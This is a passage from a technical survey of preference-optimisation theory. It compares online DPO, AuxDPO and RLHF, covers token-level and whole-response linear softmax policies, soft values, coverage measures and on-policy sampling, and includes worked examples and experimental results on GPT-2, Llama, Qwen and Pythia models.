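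Online DPO draws its pairs from the policy during training instead of from a fixed dataset. This changes the weights in the projection, which is sometimes enough to find a better policy.

Shi and colleagues give an example with rewards 24, 12 and 0, β = 1, and the same features and limit as before. The reward class matches the policy's implicit rewards, so RLHF and ordinary DPO agree. To favour response 1, the policy has to rank response 2 below response 3, which contradicts the comparisons between those two. With a fixed dataset, those comparisons keep their full weight, and DPO stops when the log-ratios of responses 1 and 2 differ by about 1.5, with a regularised reward of 15.6. Online, the policy produces response 2 less and less often, so comparisons of responses 2 and 3 become rare and lose their influence. Training then continues to the limit of 4, where the regularised reward is 20.3.

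In the earlier example with rewards 12, 12 and 0, online DPO stays at the reference policy. Shi and colleagues prove this for the PILAF sampler, which draws a pair of responses y and y′ with probability proportional to π_θ(y)π_θ(y′) divided by the slope of the logistic curve at the pair's implicit reward gap. Dividing by the slope makes the DPO gradient agree with the gradient of the KL-regularised objective when prediction errors are small. Online DPO also stays at the reference policy when both responses are sampled directly from the current policy.

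The cause is the logistic loss, which barely distinguishes a reward gap of 12 from one of 6 because labellers are nearly unanimous in both cases. When the policy starts to favour response 1, comparisons between the two equally good responses push it back. The squared error behind the RLHF objective reflects the full gap of 12, which outweighs that push. New samples can therefore correct the weights on the pairs, but they can't restore the information about large gaps that the logistic loss loses.

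### Tests with GPT-2-large

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases with GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of responses. An existing reward model for harmlessness served as the true reward, so they could score every policy exactly. They trained each method on 10,000 prompts and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

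They created the cases by restricting which weights could train. The full policy could update all its weights, while the weak policy had the first half of its layers frozen. The strong reward model was the true reward. The weak one was a copy of the fine-tuned model in which only the last layer and a linear output could learn from preference data.

| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
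| strong | full | RLHF's advantage grew as the rewards were scaled from 0.4 to 1 to 4 |
| strong | half frozen | RLHF did better |
| weak | full | online DPO did better |
| weak | half frozen | online DPO did better |

All four results, including the first, agree with the theory. In the first, the methods would be equal with unlimited data, but online DPO only approximately follows the regularised objective during training, and the possible error grows with the range of rewards.

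The experiments compare RLHF with online DPO rather than with DPO on a fixed dataset. For stability, Shi and colleagues replaced PPO with a regression that fits implicit reward gaps to reward gaps by squared error. In the first two rows, which use the strong reward model, both methods sampled from the current policy and used the same true reward, so these rows mainly compare the logistic loss with the squared loss.

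The other two rows are less informative. Online DPO computed its loss with preference probabilities from the true reward, while RLHF relied on the weak reward model, so DPO's advantage is unsurprising. Freezing half the layers shrinks the policy class but doesn't show that the full class contained the optimal policy.

Shi and colleagues cite other groups' experiments as evidence from larger models. For example, Ivison and colleagues found in tests with the Tulu 2 models that RLHF could beat DPO when it had a good reward model. These comparisons fit the theory, but they did not vary the reward and policy classes separately.

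### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, keeps the single training stage of DPO but aims for the policy that two-stage RLHF would find. It relies on an approximation that holds when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference policy. In a linear softmax policy, the KL-regularised optimum is then approximately

θ_ref + (1/β) × (the coefficients from a least-squares regression of the reward on the features),

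where the regression uses responses from the reference policy and measures rewards and features relative to their averages for each prompt. In the example, the regression of the rewards (2, 3, 1) on the features (1, −1, 0) has slope −0.5, which again gives θ = −0.05 at β = 10.

A regression splits the reward into a part that the features explain and a residual that is uncorrelated with them. Only the first part affects the local optimum. Two rewards therefore lead to the same local optimum if their difference δ satisfies

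E[δ(x,y)(φ(x,y) − φ̄(x))] = 0,

where φ̄(x) is the average feature vector for the prompt and the expectation is under the reference policy. For neural policies, the gradient of the log-probability at the starting weights takes the place of the centred features, and the accuracy of the result depends on how well this linearisation holds.

Ordinary DPO has no variable for the residual, so if the data contain reward gaps that the features cannot explain, it distorts θ to fit them. AuxDPO gives every response an extra variable δ, adds δ to the implicit reward in the loss, and requires δ to meet the condition above. Together, θ and δ can fit any reward.

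In the example, the condition requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same δ. Write c for the amount by which this exceeds the δ of response 3. The model then has to match three gaps:

- response 1 minus response 2: 2βθ = −1,
- response 1 minus response 3: βθ + c = 1,
- response 2 minus response 3: −βθ + c = 2.

The solution to all three equations is βθ = −0.5 and c = 1.5. Every prediction is now exact, so the relative counts no longer matter. After training, the developer discards δ and keeps θ.

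AuxDPO still needs coverage, although even full coverage does not fix DPO in this example. If labellers compare only responses 1 and 3, only the second equation remains, and any θ satisfies it with a suitable c. Comparing any two of the three pairs is enough to determine θ.

The local approximation can also be poor. In the runs at β = 1, AuxDPO returned θ = −0.50 for both balanced and unbalanced counts, while DPO returned −0.43 and 0.40, respectively. With rewards of 2, 3 and 1, AuxDPO's policy has a mean reward of 2.20, compared with 2.17 and 1.90 for DPO. But the exact optimum in the class at β = 1 is θ ≈ −1.0, with a mean reward of 2.42, so AuxDPO moved in the right direction but only about half as far as it should have.

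### Results on Llama and Qwen models

For language models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the exact condition on δ with a penalty. With n comparisons, AuxDPO has 2n extra variables, one for each response in the data. To compute the penalty, it multiplies each response's δ by the gradient of the reference policy's log-probability for that response, then averages the resulting vectors. The penalty grows with the length of this average.

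This version differs from the theory in how many vectors δ satisfy the condition. Over all possible responses, many do, because there are far more responses than parameters. But a training batch has only a handful of responses, and the model has up to 8 billion parameters, so the gradients of different responses are almost certainly linearly independent. Only δ = 0 then satisfies the condition exactly, and AuxDPO would reduce to DPO. To avoid this, Gopalan and colleagues add a small term that rewards large values of δ and cap each value at 1. The gains on language models therefore don't directly confirm the theoretical argument.

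The experiments compared AuxDPO with DPO, with the squared-loss variant IPO, and with DPOP, which adds a penalty to keep the probability of chosen responses high. They used two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each, and the correct option served as the chosen response and a wrong one as the rejected response. RewardBench 2 has about 1,870 prompts with chosen and rejected responses. In the in-domain tests, the models were trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. In the out-of-domain tests, they were trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

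The main comparison measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. The entries are percentage changes relative to the model before preference training.

| Model and benchmark | In-domain: DPO | In-domain: AuxDPO | Out-of-domain: DPO | Out-of-domain: AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
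| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons. IPO beat AuxDPO on the out-of-domain MMLU-Pro test of the 1B model, with a gain of 14.6%.

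A second experiment measured the accuracy of the answers Llama 3.1 8B generated on MMLU-Pro. The model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it reached 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPOP and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects with published scores. In history, for example, it fell from 38.1% to 32.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 47.4%. In-domain training narrowed the gap, with DPO at 46.6% and AuxDPO at 52.0%.

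Gopalan and colleagues also varied the share of weights that training could change, with 20 random seeds per setting. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was especially clear when training could change only the last layer or a small set of added weights. This pattern is expected if a small policy class causes DPO's errors, and it supports the theory more directly than the overall scores do. AuxDPO needs more memory than DPO. With the 8B model, most of the GPUs used about 82 GiB each for AuxDPO and 29 GiB for DPO.

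A model's generated answers are better evidence of its quality than its ranking accuracy. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* notes that a policy can shift the probability ratio of two responses in the right direction while making both less likely, with the lost probability going to responses outside the data. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports results from DPO training on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but its win rate against the reference policy peaked and then fell. The win rate of an RLHF run did not decline over the range tested, although DPO had the higher win rate at equal KL divergence while both policies were close to the reference policy.

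## Linear policies over whole responses and over single tokens

The results so far treat a response as a single choice, but a language model generates it one token at a time. Papers use "linear softmax policy" both for models that score whole responses and for models that score single tokens. The DPO loss is convex for linear models over whole responses, but sampling from them is hard. Linear models over tokens are easy to sample from, but their DPO loss may not be convex, and the class of such models may not contain the optimal policy even when the reward is linear.

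### Three models with similar names

The whole-response model gives each complete response one feature vector φ(x,y) and has one normaliser per prompt. Nika et al. and Kim et al. use it, as do Foster et al. for most of their results. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang et al., 2026) applies the plain form to sequences of H tokens. Its error bound grows as the policy's confidence in its own most likely response falls. If the limit B on the norm of θ is fixed, that confidence shrinks exponentially with H, so B has to grow in proportion to H for the bound to be useful. Increasing B this way adds little to the bound, which depends on B only logarithmically.

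The token-level model has features for each prefix together with a candidate next token. Write y_<t for the tokens before position t and y_≤t for the tokens up to and including it. In the reference-weighted form,

π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) = π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) exp(θ·φ(x,y_≤t)/β) / Z_θ(x,y_<t),

and the probability of the response is the product of these factors. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use the plain form with one θ for every position, under the name "autoregressive linear models". Shi and colleagues use the reference-weighted form with a separate θ_t for each position in their results on sample size, and Foster and colleagues do the same in a later section. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) also has separate weights at each position.

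The output-matrix model freezes a network up to its last hidden vector h(x,y_<t) and trains only the matrix that turns this vector into token scores. Token s has the score W_s·h(x,y_<t), where W_s is its row of the matrix. Razin and colleagues use a matrix of this kind, which Shi and colleagues contrast with their own model, and Zucchet and colleagues analyse an output layer of the same form. This is a token-level model whose feature vector for token s has one block per token, with h in the block for s and zeros elsewhere. Different tokens share no weights, whereas a general token-level feature map can give two synonyms similar features, so that training on one also affects the other.

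Foster and colleagues describe their whole-response class, and later their token-level class, as rich enough to capture a language model in which only the last layer can change. For responses of more than one token, this description is accurate only for the token-level class, because changing the last layer changes a separate normaliser at every prefix.

### Sampling from a whole-response policy

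Any distribution over sequences has next-token probabilities, but for a whole-response policy they are expensive to compute. Let A(x,y_≤t) be the average of exp(θ·φ(x,y)/β) over the complete responses that the reference policy would produce from the prefix y_≤t. Then

π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) = π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) × A(x,y_≤t) / A(x,y_<t).

The average A covers every possible continuation, and their number grows exponentially with length. Foster and colleagues point out that the reweighted policy may therefore have no explicit factorisation into next-token probabilities, even if the reference policy has one.

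*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) describes the same difference using the older terms "autoregressive" and "energy-based". An autoregressive model normalises each next-token distribution, so the probabilities of whole sequences automatically sum to one. An energy-based model assigns an unnormalised weight to each complete sequence, and these weights must be divided by their sum over all sequences to give probabilities. The whole-response linear softmax policy is an energy-based model whose weights are π_ref(y|x) exp(θ·φ(x,y)/β).

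DPO training compares two responses to the same prompt, so the normaliser cancels and the sum over all possible responses never has to be computed. A developer could therefore fit θ by logistic regression in seconds but still have no fast way to generate a response from the fitted policy.

Rejection sampling is exact in principle. It draws complete responses from the reference policy, accepting each with a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(x,y)/β), until it accepts one. The expected number of draws is at least the largest ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. Foster and colleagues note that for responses of H tokens, this ratio can reach 2^H even if training never more than doubles the probability of any single token. For 100 tokens, that is about 10^30. The same ratio appears in their results on the resources that exploration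 requires.

### The soft value of a prefix

The formula for next-token probabilities also applies to the optimal policy, with the true reward r(x,y) in place of θ·φ(x,y). Define the soft value of a prefix as

Q(x,y_≤t) = β log E[exp(r(x,y)/β)],

where the expectation is over completions of y_≤t by the reference policy. To get the optimal probability of the prefix, add up π*(y|x) over all its completions. The result is π_ref(y_≤t|x) exp(Q(x,y_≤t)/β) / Z(x). Dividing by the same expression for the prefix one token shorter gives

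π*(y_t | x, y_<t) = π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) exp([Q(x,y_≤t) − Q(x,y_<t)]/β).

The soft values can be computed backwards from the end of the response. If y_≤t is complete, Q is its reward. Otherwise,

Q(x,y_≤t) = β log Σ_s π_ref(s | x, y_≤t) exp(Q(x,y_≤t,s)/β),

where the sum runs over possible next tokens s. Shi and colleagues derive this recursion, following later work by Rafailov and colleagues. The soft value of the empty prefix is β log Z(x), and every soft value likewise lies between the average and the maximum reward of the continuations.

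Suppose each response has two tokens, and the reference policy chooses a or b with equal probability at both positions. Let β = 1, and let the reward be 2 for "aa" and 0 for the other three responses. The soft value of the first token "a" is log((e² + 1)/2) ≈ 1.43, and that of "b" is 0.

| Prefix | Soft value | Optimal probability that the next token is a |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0.807 |
| a | 1.43 | 0.881 |
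| b | 0 | 0.500 |

The optimal policy therefore gives "aa" a probability of 0.807 × 0.881 = 0.711, which agrees with the whole-response formula e²/(e² + 3). This requires log-odds of 1.43 in favour of a at the first position. That value is not in the reward, which depends only on whether the complete response is "aa".

A whole-response policy represents this optimum with a single feature, an indicator for "aa", and θ = 2. A token-level policy with the same single feature cannot represent it. That policy can favour a at the second position after an initial a, but the probability that its first token is a stays at 50%. Its highest possible KL-regularised reward is 0.72, compared with 0.95 for the optimal policy. It needs another feature for the first token, although the indicator alone is enough to express the reward. Foster and colleagues prove more generally that a reward can be a sum of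 linear terms, one per token, while the optimal policy lies outside the token-level class built from the same features. The optimal policy does belong to that class if the soft values are linear in the features, up to a shift that is the same for every candidate next token.

The soft value also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy follows an initial a with a second a only 1% of the time, the first token's optimal change in log-odds is 0.06 instead of 1.43, and at 99% it is 1.99. The token-level weights differ across these three cases even though people's preferences are the same. In the reference-weighted form over whole responses, θ is 2 in all three.

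Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is harder to learn than a reward model. The reward model has to represent r, while the policy has to represent soft values that combine r with the reference policy's behaviour. They suggest this is one reason developers can often use a reward model much smaller than the policy.

### Combining trained models token by token

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses a linear softmax policy over whole responses to predict the result of reinforcement learning without running it. Each feature is the log-ratio between a model already trained on another reward and the reference policy from which all the models were trained. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old rewards and each trained model is optimal for its own reward, applying the same weights to the log-ratios gives the new optimal policy exactly.

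Sampling from that policy would again require normalising over all responses, so Hamidieh and colleagues apply the weights to the log-ratios of each next token and normalise after every step. The two procedures give the same distribution if the token normalisers do not depend on the preceding tokens, but not in general.

The two-token case shows the error. Suppose a model is already optimal for a reward of 1 on "aa", and the new reward is 2 on "aa", so the correct weight on the model's log-ratio is 2. At the first position, the model has log-odds of log((e + 1)/2) = 0.62 for a. Doubling gives 1.24, but the optimal value is 1.43, because doubling a reward does not double its soft value. The log-odds for the second token are correct, but "aa" has a probability of 0.683 instead of 0.711.

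This error need not be large in practice. In experiments with Qwen3 language models where the new reward combined the old ones, the token-by-token version recovered most of the reward gained by actual training.

### Normalisers that do not cancel

Token-level normalisers also change the DPO loss. The log-ratio of a response is now a sum over its tokens,

log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = Σ_t [θ·φ(x,y_≤t)/β − log Z_θ(x,y_<t)].

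Two responses to the same prompt share a normaliser at every position up to and including the one where they first differ. After that, their prefixes are different, and so are their normalisers. The implicit reward gap between y_w and y_l is therefore

θ·Σ_t φ(x,y_w,≤t) − θ·Σ_t φ(x,y_l,≤t) − β Σ_t log Z_θ(x,y_w,<t) + β Σ_t log Z_θ(x,y_l,<t).

The first two terms are linear in θ, but the last two are not, except when the responses differ only in their final token. When the last two terms are nonlinear, DPO is no longer logistic regression on fixed feature differences.

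Each log Z_θ is a convex function of θ. The chosen response's normalisers enter the gap with a minus sign, which preserves the convexity of the loss, but the rejected response's normalisers enter with a plus sign, which can destroy it. Write u for the implicit reward gap. For one comparison, the Hessian of the loss is

σ′(u) ∇u ∇uᵀ + (σ(−u)/β)(C_w − C_l),

where C_w adds up the covariance matrices of the next-token features at each position of the chosen response, under the current policy, and C_l does the same for the rejected response. If the policy's next-token choices vary more along the rejected response, the loss can curve downwards.

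For example, take two tokens, a uniform reference policy, β = 1 and a single feature, which is 1 for the token a after an initial b and 0 otherwise. The weight θ then controls only what follows b. The policy gives "aa" a probability of 1/4 whatever θ is, "ba" a probability of σ(θ)/2 and "bb" a probability of σ(−θ)/2. Suppose the data contain two comparisons, in which labellers prefer "aa" to "ba" and "aa" to "bb". The total loss is

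log(1 + 2σ(θ)) + log(1 + 2σ(−θ)).

At θ = 0, the reference policy, this equals log 4, or 1.39. It falls towards log 3, or 1.10, as θ goes to plus or minus infinity. The reference policy thus has the highest loss in the class, but the gradient there is zero, so gradient descent starting there would never move. A whole-response policy with the same feature has the loss log(1 + e^θ) + log 2, which is convex, and minimizing it lowers the probability of "ba". The example is artificial, because a weight on the first token would let the token-level policy avoid b altogether, but it shows that linear features alone do not make the loss convex.

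In the token-level model, the loss for training on example answers, without rejected ones, remains convex because the only normalisers in it are those of the examples. Chen and colleagues show that the error from this kind of training can grow with the response length H. They construct a one-parameter class in which, for any method of estimating a policy in the class from n examples, there is a true policy in the class from which the estimate has a KL divergence of at least H/(4n) with probability at least 1/4. The divergence grows with length because a small error in θ recurs at every token and adds up. The bound for whole-response policies, which is about the squared error in θ, does not grow with length.

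### Sparse rewards and dense policies

In the reference-weighted whole-response model with shared features, reward learning and DPO solve the same regression, so they need the same number of comparisons. Shi and colleagues show that the numbers can differ in the token-level model if the reward is sparse, meaning that it depends on only k of the d features. The soft value of the first token can depend on all d features, so the policy's weights may be dense even when the reward's weights are sparse.

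They prove this for a constructed task with two tokens. With β = 1, the reward for a first token s and a second token s′ is

w_sparse·ψ(s) + [the first entry of ψ(s,s′)],

where w_sparse has k nonzero entries. The feature vector of the second token is ψ(s,s′) = ψ(s′) + (w_dense·ψ(s)) e₁, where e₁ has a 1 in the first entry and zeros elsewhere. The second token's first feature thus contains a dense function of the first token. The reference policy chooses the second token independently of the first, so the soft value of s is

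w_sparse·ψ(s) + w_dense·ψ(s) + a constant.

For the first token, a reward model needs the weights w_sparse, while the policy needs w_sparse + w_dense. To keep the problem tractable, Shi and colleagues fix the second token's weights at their true value for both learners and use only comparisons in which each response repeats its first token. These restrictions reduce the two-token problem to a single token. The theorem does not cover responses of three or more tokens.

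Error is measured as the average squared error in the reward gaps on the compared pairs. A reward learner that searches over all sets of k features has an error of order (k log d)/n. DPO by maximum likelihood has an error of order d/n, and by the theorem, no estimator of the DPO weights can do better than this order in the worst case once n is at least of order d², up to logarithms. With d = 1,000, k = 10, n = 10 million and all constants set to 1, the errors are about 0.000007 for reward learning and 0.0001 for DPO.

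Searching over all sets of k features is impractical when d is large. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical method, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, but its error bound is of order √(k log d/n). In the same example this is 0.0026, worse than DPO's. This bound is smaller than d/n only when n is below d²/(k log d), and the lower bound for DPO applies only at larger n. They therefore prove the separation only for the impractical estimator.

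The lower bound also depends on treating w_dense as unknown to the DPO learner. The labels for both learners come from the same vector, e₁ + w_dense + w_sparse, but the reward learner doesn't have to estimate w_dense because the second token's features already supply it. A DPO learner that can evaluate those features and the reference policy can compute w_dense from the soft value of the second token. It could then search for first-token weights that differ from w_dense in only k coordinates, and the paper's own lemma for this kind of search gives an error of order k log d/n. The result shows that sparsity is harder to detect in the policy's weights, but a learner that accounts for the soft value can still exploit it.

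The size of the advantage depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Yao and colleagues that a reward model on frozen pretrained features can be effective using 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights. With d = 1,000, this makes k log d about 290 to 520, so the ideal advantage over DPO is a factor of two or three, ignoring constants.

### The sample-size test with GPT-2-large

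Shi and colleagues also compared the two approaches on GPT-2-large, using 1,000 to 9,000 training comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. They ran the test once with labels for which response was better and once with labels for which was safer. The DPO model kept its output matrix and learned an implicit reward. They replaced that matrix in the reward model with a linear layer that returns one number for the whole response. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training data.

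Reward learning did better than DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label as the number of comparisons shrank. This agrees with the direction of the theorem, but neither learner used a sparse estimator, and the experiment did not measure whether the true reward was sparse. The models also differed in how they produced a reward, so the gap in performance could instead reflect how implicit rewards generalise to new responses. A more direct test would vary the sparsity of a known reward while holding the network and the number of comparisons fixed.

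## Sampling new responses during training

A developer can sample new responses from the policy as it trains, collect labels for them and train on the results, instead of relying on a fixed dataset. As the policy improves, it produces good responses more often, so later comparisons are more informative. This works less well when good responses are so rare that the policy hardly ever produces one. The learner then has to search for them, which can take a lot of computation even when it needs few labels.

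### Two measures of coverage

Coverage compares the policy that supplies the responses with the policy the learner wants. The simplest measure is the largest ratio of their probabilities,

C_ratio = max over x and y of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

A large C_ratio means poor coverage. If it is 1,000, the optimal policy gives some response 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does. When rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the normaliser Z(x) is at least 1, so C_ratio is at most exp(R_max/β).

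In the linear class, the learner has only d weights to estimate, and comparisons of some responses reveal the rewards of others. Kim and colleagues therefore compare feature covariances. Let Cov(π) be the covariance matrix of the features among π's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Their measure, written here as C_feat, is the smallest number C for which

vᵀCov(π*)v ≤ C vᵀCov(π_ref)v for every direction v.

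When the two responses in a comparison are drawn independently from π_ref, the average of ΔφΔφᵀ is 2Cov(π_ref), where Δφ is the difference between their features. The covariance matrix therefore measures how much information a typical comparison gives about each direction in feature space.

Suppose every response has or lacks each of 20 properties, and each property is one feature. The reference policy includes each property independently with probability 0.5, and the optimal policy does so with probability 0.9. A response with all 20 properties is then 1.8^20, or about 127,000, times as likely under the optimal policy. But C_feat is only 0.36, because each feature has a variance of 0.09 under the optimal policy and 0.25 under the reference policy. The learner will almost never see a response with all 20 properties. Such a response isn't necessary for learning the weights, because two ordinary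 responses differ in about ten properties, and comparing them gives information about those ten weights.

C_feat never exceeds C_ratio, because an average of squares under π* is at most C_ratio times the same average under π_ref. The two are similar in size when a rare response has a feature that no other response has. If the reference policy gives such a response probability 0.001 and the optimal policy gives it probability 0.5, C_ratio is 500 and C_feat is about 250.

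Feature coverage can be good even if the data never contain the best response. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO can then raise the probability of the best response while lowering that of every response in the data. In the example with short, medium and long answers and a uniform reference policy, let β = 1 and let the reward equal the length feature (−1, 0 or 1). Labellers compare only the short and medium answers and tend to prefer the medium one. With enough labels, DPO learns a weight of 1 and gives the short, medium and long answers probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The medium answer's probability falls from 0.33 even though labellers tended to prefer it, and the unseen long answer's probability rises. This result is correct only because the reward is linear in length.

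### What the starting policy's responses can teach

Kim and colleagues prove a limit for any method that learns only from pairs sampled from the starting policy. They use one prompt with d responses, each with its own indicator feature. The starting policy concentrates on one response, while the candidate optimal policies are nearly uniform. Most sampled pairs contain the same response twice and reveal nothing. For any method, some candidate gives an expected KL(π* ‖ π̂) of at least order

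C/n,

up to a cap of 1/d², where π̂ is the learned policy and n the number of comparisons. C is the worst value of C_feat for any sampling policy whose parameters lie within distance R of the optimum. In this construction it is about e^R.

Earlier lower bounds showed that a learner may need about C_ratio samples to see a rare good response even once. Kim and colleagues' bound shows that poor coverage still slows learning after that, because the factor C multiplies the usual 1/n rate for fixed data.

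### How each round improves the next

In each round of on-policy DPO, the current policy generates two responses to each of n prompts, labellers compare them, and the learner minimises the DPO loss on the new batch. The loss uses the original reference policy in every round.

Write w for θ/β, so that the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(w·φ), and let r_k bound the distance between the current w and the optimal one at round k. The proof of progress has four steps:

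- With n labels, the learner predicts preferences between the current policy's responses with an average squared error of order 1/n.
- The slope of the logistic curve converts this into a bound on errors in reward gaps, and so on eᵀCov(π_k)e, where e is the new error in w and π_k is the current policy.
- Replacing Cov(π_k) with Cov(π*) increases the bound by at most a factor C(r_k), the worst value of C_feat for any sampling policy within distance r_k of the optimum.
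- The assumption that every eigenvalue of Cov(π*) is at least λ turns the result into a bound on the length of e.

The outcome is a recursion,

r_{k+1}² = a C(r_k),

where a shrinks like 1/n, apart from a logarithm. A more accurate policy has better coverage, and better coverage makes the next estimate more accurate.

By the earlier bound on probability ratios, C(r) is at most e^(2r). *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a slightly sharper bound on the probability ratio by replacing the 2 in the exponent with the largest distance between the feature vectors of two responses to the same prompt.

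Suppose C(r) = e^(2r), the starting distance is 4, and the batch is large enough that √a = 0.05. The recursion gives distances of 2.73, 0.77, 0.11, 0.056 and 0.053 after the first five batches. By then, coverage is nearly perfect and only a larger batch can reduce the error further. If the batches were less than about 47% as large, the bound after the first batch would exceed 4 and the argument would guarantee no progress. This is the coverage threshold in Kim and colleagues' theorem. If every batch came from the starting policy, the same bound would reach 0.053 only after about 2,700 batches.

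By the theorem, the error thus shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, down to a floor set by the batch size. To bring the error in w below ε, an offline learner needs at least order C/ε² comparisons, where C = C(R). On-policy DPO needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε), again ignoring some logarithms. The 1/ε² term remains, but C, which is large when coverage is poor, no longer multiplies it. With C = 10,000, R = 5, ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the offline learner needs at least a million comparisons and the on-policy learner needs about 40,000, in four rounds of 10,000.

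The batches can differ in size. The number of comparisons needed to shrink the error by a fixed factor is proportional to C(r)/r², which is large at the start because coverage is poor and large at the end because the remaining error is small. The rounds in between can use smaller batches.

These results give rates, but their constants are too large to guide the choice of batch size in practice. If θ has length at most 1, the constant in the recursion is about 2,800 before dividing by λ, and λ is at most about 1/d. A small β makes λ even smaller, because the optimal policy then concentrates on a few responses and its features vary little. If a policy always gives the same response, comparisons provide no information. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) addresses this problem in RLHF experiments on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model by evaluating policies that always choose the most likely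 token but collecting comparisons with more varied sampling.

### A designed sample that needs two rounds

Kim and colleagues also propose a method whose guarantee does not depend on coverage or λ. The method draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen before training to make the features as informative as possible.

For each prompt, they choose the distribution over responses that minimises the largest value of

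(φ(x,y) − φ̄(x))ᵀ Cov⁻¹ (φ(x,y) − φ̄(x)),

where φ̄(x) and Cov are the mean and covariance of the features under that distribution. This quantity measures how uncertain the learner would be about response y. A classical result in experimental design, the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, implies that the best achievable maximum is d. In the length example, the best design gives the short and long answers probability 1/2 each. The variance is then 1 and the maximum is 1, compared with 1.5 under uniform sampling. A similar calculation chooses the prompts, and the combined design keeps the maximum below d².

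The designed half of the first batch makes the estimate accurate enough in every direction that the resulting policy covers the optimal one well. In the second round, responses sampled from that policy make the estimate more precise in the directions that matter for the optimal policy. For small ε and bounded rewards, it takes about dR²/ε² comparisons per round to bring the error, measured with Cov(π*), below ε.

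The design doesn't depend on coverage because it ignores how likely the reference policy is to give each response. Half the designed sample would be long answers even if the reference policy gave them with a probability of one in a million. For a language model, the computation would have to consider every possible response to every prompt, and many of the most distinctive feature vectors might belong to gibberish that labellers can't usefully compare. The result is therefore more useful as evidence that well-chosen data can replace many rounds of sampling than as a practical procedure for developers.

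### Experiments with on-policy training

Kim and colleagues first tested on-policy DPO on summarisation, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a larger reward model that labelled the pairs. Over five rounds, on-policy DPO's win rate and reward improved substantially. DPO that reused the first round's data for five epochs levelled off early and then got worse.

In a larger test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, again with a reward model as the labeller. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with a reference model's answer. The starting model scored 32.0%.

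| Method | Off-policy, last epoch | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with calibration | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

The last three methods learn from the reward model's scores instead of sampled preference labels. Without label noise, a linear learner with an exact linear reward would not need repeated rounds, because d linearly independent feature differences determine θ. Preference distillation trains on the preference probabilities that the scores imply. REBEL uses squared error to fit the policy's log-ratios to reward gaps, but measures the log-ratios against the previous round's policy. If every round succeeds at a fixed β, the policy after K rounds is proportional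 to π_ref exp(Kr/β), which is the optimum for a penalty of β/K. More rounds therefore push the policy towards a single response. REBEL's decline after round 3 is consistent with this explanation, but it is less than one percentage point. The calibrated version subtracts part of the reward that the policy already reflects.

On-policy DPO finished 4.1 points above off-policy DPO, and scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning were similar. However, the on-policy runs also received new comparisons in every round, while the off-policy runs repeated the same ones. The theory compares learners with equal numbers of labels, so a closer test would give the off-policy learner three batches of new responses from the starting model. Three rounds are also too few to tell exponential convergence from ordinary diminishing returns.

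New samples can help even without labels. DPO applies its penalty only through the responses in the dataset, so a flexible policy can move probability to other responses without penalty. Song and colleagues add a KL penalty computed on new samples from the current policy. On summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, this raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. In the reference-weighted linear class, a limit on the length of θ already bounds how much probability can move in this way.

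### Searching for rare responses

Online DPO does not deliberately try responses to which its current policy assigns low probability. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that it can therefore fail even with only two possible responses. For β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy under which the better response is so rare that, with constant probability, online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the optimal regularised reward for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

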